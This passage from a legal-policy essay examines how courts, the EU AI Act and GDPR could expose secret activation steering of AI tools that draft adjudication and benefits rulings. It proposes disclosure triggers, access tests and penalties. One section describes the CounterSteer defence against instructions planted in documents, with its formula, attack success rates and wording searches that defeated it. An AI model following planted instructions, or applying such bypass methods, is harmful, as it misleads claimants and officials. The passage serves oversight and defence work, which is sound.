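A month earlier, a California court had reached the opposite result. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin set aside a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Lin's ruling concerns a different statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" and is harder to apply to an American company that states its restrictions openly. The appeals court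 said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny, but it rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim in the case before it. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

The appeals ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

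### When the EU treats a justice tool as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act imposes more detailed duties than any of these US rules, but the relevant duties have not taken effect. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Systems for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design first.

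The list includes AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also includes similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, which would cover an AI arbitrator. A separate entry covers tools public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, so a European version of Nevada's tool would probably be high-risk even if no court used it. Other entries cover some tools for policing, asylum and visas.

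A listed tool is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing the decision, and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task, preparatory work, or improving something a person has already finished. Sir Colin Birss uses Copilot to look for inconsistencies in a completed judgment, and a tool used that way might qualify. The vendor makes this assessment itself and must document it. It could describe a summarising tool as preparatory, even though a steered summary might change the outcome of a close case.

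The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability or behaviour. A tool that rates claimants' credibility would therefore remain high-risk.

General chatbots are different because the classification depends on the purpose for which the vendor supplies the system. If a court uses an ordinary chatbot for legal analysis, it may become the "provider" under the Act and take on most of the duties that would otherwise fall on the vendor. The court could not easily perform these duties because it has no access to the model's internals.

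### What the AI Act would reveal

A provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it on file for ten years. The documentation must cover the system's design, what the provider built it to optimise, any outside models and how the provider modified them, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. A steering vector clearly belongs in this documentation, so regulators who asked for it would learn of the vector unless the vendor falsified a document that the law requires.

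The Act's logging duty is vaguer. A high-risk system must automatically record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, but the Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. A vendor could log each question, answer and time without recording which vectors were active. The Act also does not require a tamper-evident log or a signed attestation of what ran.

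Providers and the agencies that use their systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. Six months may be too short for a legal dispute. If a tool helped deny a claim in January and a court heard the challenge in October, the vendor could lawfully have deleted the logs in July.

Adding a steering vector later could count as a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Steering that made a tool less accurate, or biased against some claimants, would probably qualify. The provider would then have to reassess the system. An agency or outside contractor that made the change would take over the provider's duties.

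However, for justice and benefits tools, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. Someone who secretly steered the tool would have no reason to report the modification. If the steering vector was already in the tool at the first assessment, adding it did not count as a modification.

The Act's strongest provisions for finding steering are those that give authorities access. Regulators can obtain a provider's documentation, logs and datasets. They can also get the source code, which could reveal steering, if they need it to assess compliance and other audits have proved insufficient. The Act doesn't specify whether "source code" includes the weights or a separate vector file, so a vendor might dispute what the request covers, as Workday did in its discrimination case. Giving a regulator false or incomplete information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million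 or 1% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

When a court uses the AI, regulators must not interfere with judges' independence or judicial work, so an inspector could examine the vendor's software but might be unable to obtain the prompts and drafts from a particular case.

People affected by a high-risk system gain two rights. The agency must tell them that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If a decision based on the system's output significantly harms them, they can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This would give a benefits claimant more than she gets under the US memos. But the agency gives the explanation, and it can't describe a vector that its vendor has hidden. It might sincerely describe the declared model to a claimant even though a steered one had drafted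 her ruling.

### What EU data-protection law already gives claimants

Some protections for claimants in the EU don't start until December 2027, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them only in limited circumstances, such as when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. When such a decision is lawful, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

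A human signature does not always take an agency outside these rules. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused her. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

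By the same logic, a tool's draft could count as an automated decision if referees nearly always sign it. An agency whose referees often reject drafts would have a better case that the drafts are not automated decisions. Agencies should therefore record how often referees change or reject drafts, because that figure could determine which rules apply.

SCHUFA was responsible for its own scoring, whereas a vendor that handles claimants' data for an agency normally acts on the agency's instructions, which leaves most of the duties with the agency. Secret steering could make the vendor responsible, because under the GDPR a company that goes beyond its instructions and decides for itself why and how to process the data becomes responsible for that processing. A vendor that used claimants' files to favour its other customers would arguably have gone beyond its instructions in this way, and claimants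 could then demand information from it directly.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what such a person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The word "actually" matters for steering, because an accurate description of the declared model would be the wrong answer if a different calculation had produced the result.

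The Court also held that trade secrecy does not automatically defeat such requests. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A judge or regulator could therefore see the steering vector even if the claimant's expert does not.

The Court suggested that a company could explain a decision by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to matched-case testing, applied to the claimant's own file. If the comparison showed that a benefits tool would have granted her claim had she worked for another employer, she would have specific evidence of unequal treatment without access to the model's internals. The company would have to run the comparison on the system that decided her case, because an unsteered copy would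 not show the difference.

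## Which changes should be disclosed, to whom, and what should follow if they are hidden?

Vendors change their systems constantly, often for good reasons, so a rule meant to expose hidden steering also has to account for ordinary updates. Chauvin and colleagues list faster software, new hardware and fixes for newly found ways around a model's safety rules among the usual causes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while changing the model behind it through ten documented releases. Of the nine AI companies the paper examined, eight published a list of changes, but only two flagged the changes that affected safety.

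### A steering vector worth having

An agency might want some steering switched on permanently. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, describes a vector that protects a model against instructions planted in documents, such as the white text in the Connecticut filing. He built it with the usual subtraction method, from runs in which a model followed planted instructions and runs in which it resisted them. The serving software subtracts the resulting direction, d, at a few layers from every token of a retrieved document:

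h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here α is the strength and σ is how much activations normally vary along d. The rest of the formula restores the activations to their original size. The edit is always on, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

Russinovich tested the defence on five models with public weights, using simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Attackers succeeded in 10% to 49% of runs without the defence and in 0.6% to 7.9% with it. The models kept 93% to 100% of their normal performance on harmless tasks, and the added delay was too small to measure.

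The defence can still impair a model's reading. When Russinovich put test questions inside the steered text, one model's mathematics score did not change, but its multiple-choice score fell by 10.8 points and its instruction-following score fell by 15.2. In a benefits tool, the steered text would include the claimant's evidence. The agency would need to check that the tool still processed this evidence correctly, and claimants would have a good reason to know about the edit.

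### Why a ban and a duty to report everything both fail

A ban on steering would remove this defence but would not stop a determined vendor from introducing a similar bias by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

A duty to notify everyone of every change would also fail, because, as Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity*, it would overwhelm users with trivial information. A vendor could also hide an important change among hundreds of routine notices. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject not telling users about updates, because people who rely on a tool would not know that its behaviour had changed. They reject stopping updates as well, because the tool would gradually stop fitting its environment. A benefits agency could tolerate a freeze better than most users, but it would still need security fixes.

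The practical question is which changes deserve a notice. A complete log can hold the rest.

### Two tests for a change that matters

Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for federal agencies. A change is material if it significantly affects outcomes, the system's reasoning or particular groups of people. A switch to a different model architecture might also count. For outcomes, the agency would set a threshold in advance, such as a given change in the approval rate. For reasoning, it could run the same test cases before and after an update and compare the model's activations.

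After a material change, the agency would update its records, give notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo calls this less onerous than the full public comment process for new rules. But he argues that a model change that alters the standard being applied effectively amends the agency's rule, so the ordinary process for amending rules should apply. He doesn't make clear which changes need only the lighter process and which need the full one.

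Ferrario and Hatherley start with the tool's users. "Update opacity" occurs when expert users can't explain why the current version gives a different answer from an earlier one to the same input. They imagine a hospital tool that recommends whether to treat, transfer or monitor stroke patients. After an update, its average accuracy improves slightly, but its recommendations for some elderly patients change. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps a patient who needed a transfer under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The developer can show that the tool met its requirements and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

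To decide when to warn users, Ferrario and Hatherley would record several measures of the tool's behaviour at adoption, m(0), and again after each update, m(t). The developer would disclose the update if

Δ(m(0), m(t)) > ε

where Δ is a distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is a threshold. The comparison is always with the tool as first adopted, so a vendor can't avoid notice by splitting one large change into ten small ones.

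Whether an agency detects a change depends on what it measures. In the earlier example, a vector cuts the grant rate from 50% to 40% in one of 20 equally common types of appeal. The overall rate falls by only half a point, so a two-point threshold would miss it. Adding up the sizes of the changes across all 20 types would not help much. If grant rates are near 50% and the agency compares 385 old appeals of each type with 385 new ones, chance alone produces a total of about 58 points, give or take 10, and the vector adds only about 7. The agency would do better to run one fixed set of past appeals through both versions at temperature zero and examine each type separately.

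The table applies both tests to three changes.

| Change | Caputo's trigger | Ferrario and Hatherley's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor compresses the model to make it faster | No notice if outcomes, reasoning and effects on groups stay much the same | No notice if the measures barely move |
| The vendor adds an always-on defence against planted instructions | Notice if the tool now weighs filed evidence differently | Notice if drafts change enough to mislead referees who know the old version |
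| The vendor adds a vector that lowers grants in one type of appeal | Notice, if the agency measures that type | Notice, if the agency measures that type |

The two tests protect different people. An update can undermine the expectations a referee has formed by reading hundreds of drafts. A claimant making her first appeal has no such expectations, so Caputo's focus on outcomes is a better guide to what she should be told. Disclosing the vector in the last row would not make it acceptable, because an agency has no authority to favour a vendor's customers.

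Both tests also rely on someone measuring a change's effects, which a vendor that is hiding a vector won't volunteer to do. Abraham and Bucknall propose a "component trigger" that doesn't depend on effects. The vendor would have to log, within a fixed period, any change to listed parts of the system, such as its instructions, filters or retrieval. Abraham and Bucknall would combine this with triggers for new capabilities and for drift in behaviour.

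Their list of components doesn't include steering vectors or edits to token probabilities, but a rule for adjudication should. A vendor that left a vector out of the log would then have broken the rule even if nobody could show that the vector changed a ruling. Vendors should also have to declare every vector present at adoption, since a rule that covered only changes would miss these.

An agency could go further and refuse any update that fails the agency's own tests. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) call these checkpoints "compatibility gates" in *Test Before You Deploy*. These gates work only if the vendor can't replace the model without the agency's knowledge.

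### Caputo's dossier and "deference to audit"

Caputo would require a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's role, data, test results, known weaknesses and monitoring plan, and name the officials responsible. It would also include a change log and state any limits the vendor places on access. The level of detail would depend on the stakes.

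The dossier would become part of the administrative record, so a court would receive it without the claimant having to show bad faith. Caputo's examples for the change log include retraining, new data sources, and changes to the processing before and after the model runs. Activation steering happens while the model runs, so the log should have a separate entry for it.

Under "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Caputo suggests three kinds of auditor: units inside agencies, outside government bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central reviewer for high-impact systems.

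That last condition could bring back the Catch-22 from the source-code cases. A claimant who suspects steering usually can't point to a specific flaw, and the presumption would strengthen the agency's position. The audit may also have covered a different system from the one that decided her case. Abraham and Bucknall found no company among the nine that let an outsider confirm it was serving the model it had evaluated. A court should therefore grant the presumption only when the agency can show, for example by attestation, that the audited version produced the disputed draft.

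Caputo raises the objection that his plan adds procedure to a government already slowed by it. He replies that agencies can reuse one audit across many decisions, so oversight costs should grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. He accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs grow in step with complexity. Nobody has yet tested this on an agency's live system.

### Who should see what

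Ferrario and Hatherley recommend giving each audience only what it can use. In their hospital example, doctors would see a short banner in the tool and auditors would get a full record. For adjudication, the division could look like this:

| Audience | What they would receive | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The tool's role, its current version, dated notices of material changes, and test results by type of case | Notice that unusual rulings began after a change |
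| Referees and judges | A short notice in the tool about which drafts may differ | Check those drafts more closely |
| The parties | The log entry for their case and, under a protective order, the change log | Identify the version and make a specific request |
| A court-appointed expert | The weights, vectors, code and stored cases | Replay the decision and measure a vector's effect |
| A regulator | The same material for every version and customer | Find steering that slightly affects many people |

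The expert matters most for claimants without lawyers, who could do little with a change log. US federal judges can already appoint their own experts.

Public notices would be more useful if outsiders could test the tools. But Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read as prohibiting it. They recommend legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

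### The three-part access test

When a vendor refuses access, Cen and colleagues would have the judge apply a test in three steps.

1. **Is there an imbalance that access would fix?** The judge compares what each side has in seven categories: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her case, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the other side has.
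2. **Is the request proportionate?** The judge works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the ratio for that minimum.
3. **Is there a safer alternative?** The vendor can offer another kind of access if it is equally useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

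Suppose a claimant alleges that a tool disfavours people who worked for one employer. The minimum disclosure might be a sample of past cases and permission to run test appeals. If the judge scores its benefit at 6 and its risk at 2, the ratio of benefit to risk is 3. A request for the full weights, with a benefit of 10 and a risk of 5, has a ratio of 2 and fails. A request for only the vectors and change log, with a benefit of 8 and a risk of 2, has a ratio of 4 and passes.

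The scores are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. Cen and colleagues allow any consistent unit, including money, but a vendor would probably score the risk of a leak very high. The test is useful mainly because both sides have to argue about particular kinds of access, and the vendor can't end the discussion by invoking trade secrecy.

The third step depends on their view that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who alleges that the vendor lied about using a steering vector should refuse such a substitution, because she needs evidence from inside the system.

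A substitute can also leave the claimant dependent on the other side's equipment. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the company let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines. Cen and colleagues report that the experts' programs and search results on one machine were lost partway through the search. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed how the experts had used the machine. An expert looking for steering should therefore keep independent copies of all results.

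If the vendor has deleted the logs, the claimant may be unable to prove her case even with everything the vendor still has, and the test would then end at the first step in the vendor's favour. A judge should therefore deal with missing records before applying the test.

### What should follow if a vendor hid a change

A court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. In US federal lawsuits, a judge can draw this inference about lost electronic records only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them, so a vendor that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days would usually avoid it. A statute could prevent this by setting a retention period for adjudication tools and allowing the inference whenever the required logs are missing. The inference would have to apply against the agency as well,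 or the agency could blame its vendor.

Cen and colleagues would also let a vendor accept an adverse inference instead of granting access. This would serve the public poorly if the vendor has steered thousands of cases, because it could concede one small claim and keep the vector secret. A judge should refuse the offer when other people may be affected.

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) discusses two ways to shift the burden of proof for AI training data, and both could be adapted to steering. The milder one requires the developer to produce some evidence, but the claimant must still persuade the court. The stronger one comes from US patent law. If a patent holder has made a reasonable effort to find out whether a rival used the patented process, and shows a substantial likelihood that it did, the patent holder can make the rival prove that it didn't.

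A claimant could meet a similar standard by showing a significant result from an outside test and evidence that a request for logs was refused. The vendor would then have to prove that the declared model wrote the draft. This could be unfair to a vendor whose results differed because of a harmless software fault, but a vendor that had kept certificates and replay records could defend itself at little expense.

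Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a flawed AI system influenced could leave huge numbers of people waiting, including many the flaw did not affect. He would often send the matter back to the agency without cancelling the decisions, but accepts that cancellation may be necessary if the system systematically denied benefits to eligible people.

Good logs make a targeted remedy possible. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 appeals a year and normally grants half, but a steering vector lowered the grant rate to 40% in 500 of them. The agency denied 300 of those 500 appeals, about 50 of them because of the steering. If the logs identify the affected appeals, the agency can rehear the 300 denials without the tool. Without such logs, it would have to consider all of the year's roughly 5,050 denials. The deadline for a new hearing should run from the day the agency tells the claimant about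 the steering, because the ordinary deadline will often have passed.

The contract should make the vendor pay for rehearing affected cases, but that may not be enough to deter it. If a vendor expects to gain $1 million from secretly steering the AI and sees a 5% chance of discovery, only a penalty above $20 million makes the plan unprofitable. US courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a party instead of estimating the other side's loss, so a statute would have to authorize a penalty that large. Better logs would help more, because if they raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a $2 million penalty would remove the expected gain. A lower penalty for vendors that promptly report their own mistakes would give them a reason not to hide accidental changes.

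### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Courts already have ways to limit the cost of access. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case over old emails, the judge ordered a sample of backup tapes restored to see whether a full search was worthwhile, then made the employee pay part of the bill. A judge could likewise order a replay of 50 appeals before deciding whether to order a replay of 5,000. But few benefits claimants could afford even part of the cost, so the agency or vendor would have to pay.

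Caputo proposes protective orders to address the trade-secrecy objection, and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. That is a fair condition for a public contract, but some vendors might not bid. Agencies could then be left with weaker tools, whose ordinary mistakes might harm more claimants than steering would.

The security objection is that disclosing a defence helps attackers. Russinovich tested this by giving simulated attackers the exact vector and strength, and they succeeded in only 2 of 52 attempts. The defence was much weaker against attacks that changed a detail inside a legitimate action, such as the account number in a payment. A search through different wordings defeated the defence in 13 of 18 such cases, without access to the vector. An agency could therefore announce that a defence is running but disclose the vector and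 the list of known weaknesses only to experts and regulators.

Disclosure can also create false confidence. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that New York's court rules and professional guidance on AI repeatedly call for training, checklists and careful review where evidence about error rates is missing. When the court system's technology division approves a tool, it certifies that the tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. A judge could easily misunderstand that approval, and an agency's announcement that a benefits tool had "passed its audit" would carry the same risk. The announcement should name the version the auditors tested, the types of appeal they used and the errors they found, and state whether they looked for steering.

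Logs can also mislead. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that even a tamper-evident record can't establish a legal finding unless it connects the recorded events to the legal category at issue. An entry showing that a vector was active at 10:02 would not establish that the tool treated a claimant unequally. The log would also have to link the vector to her appeal, and an expert would have to run the appeal through the tool with and without the vector.
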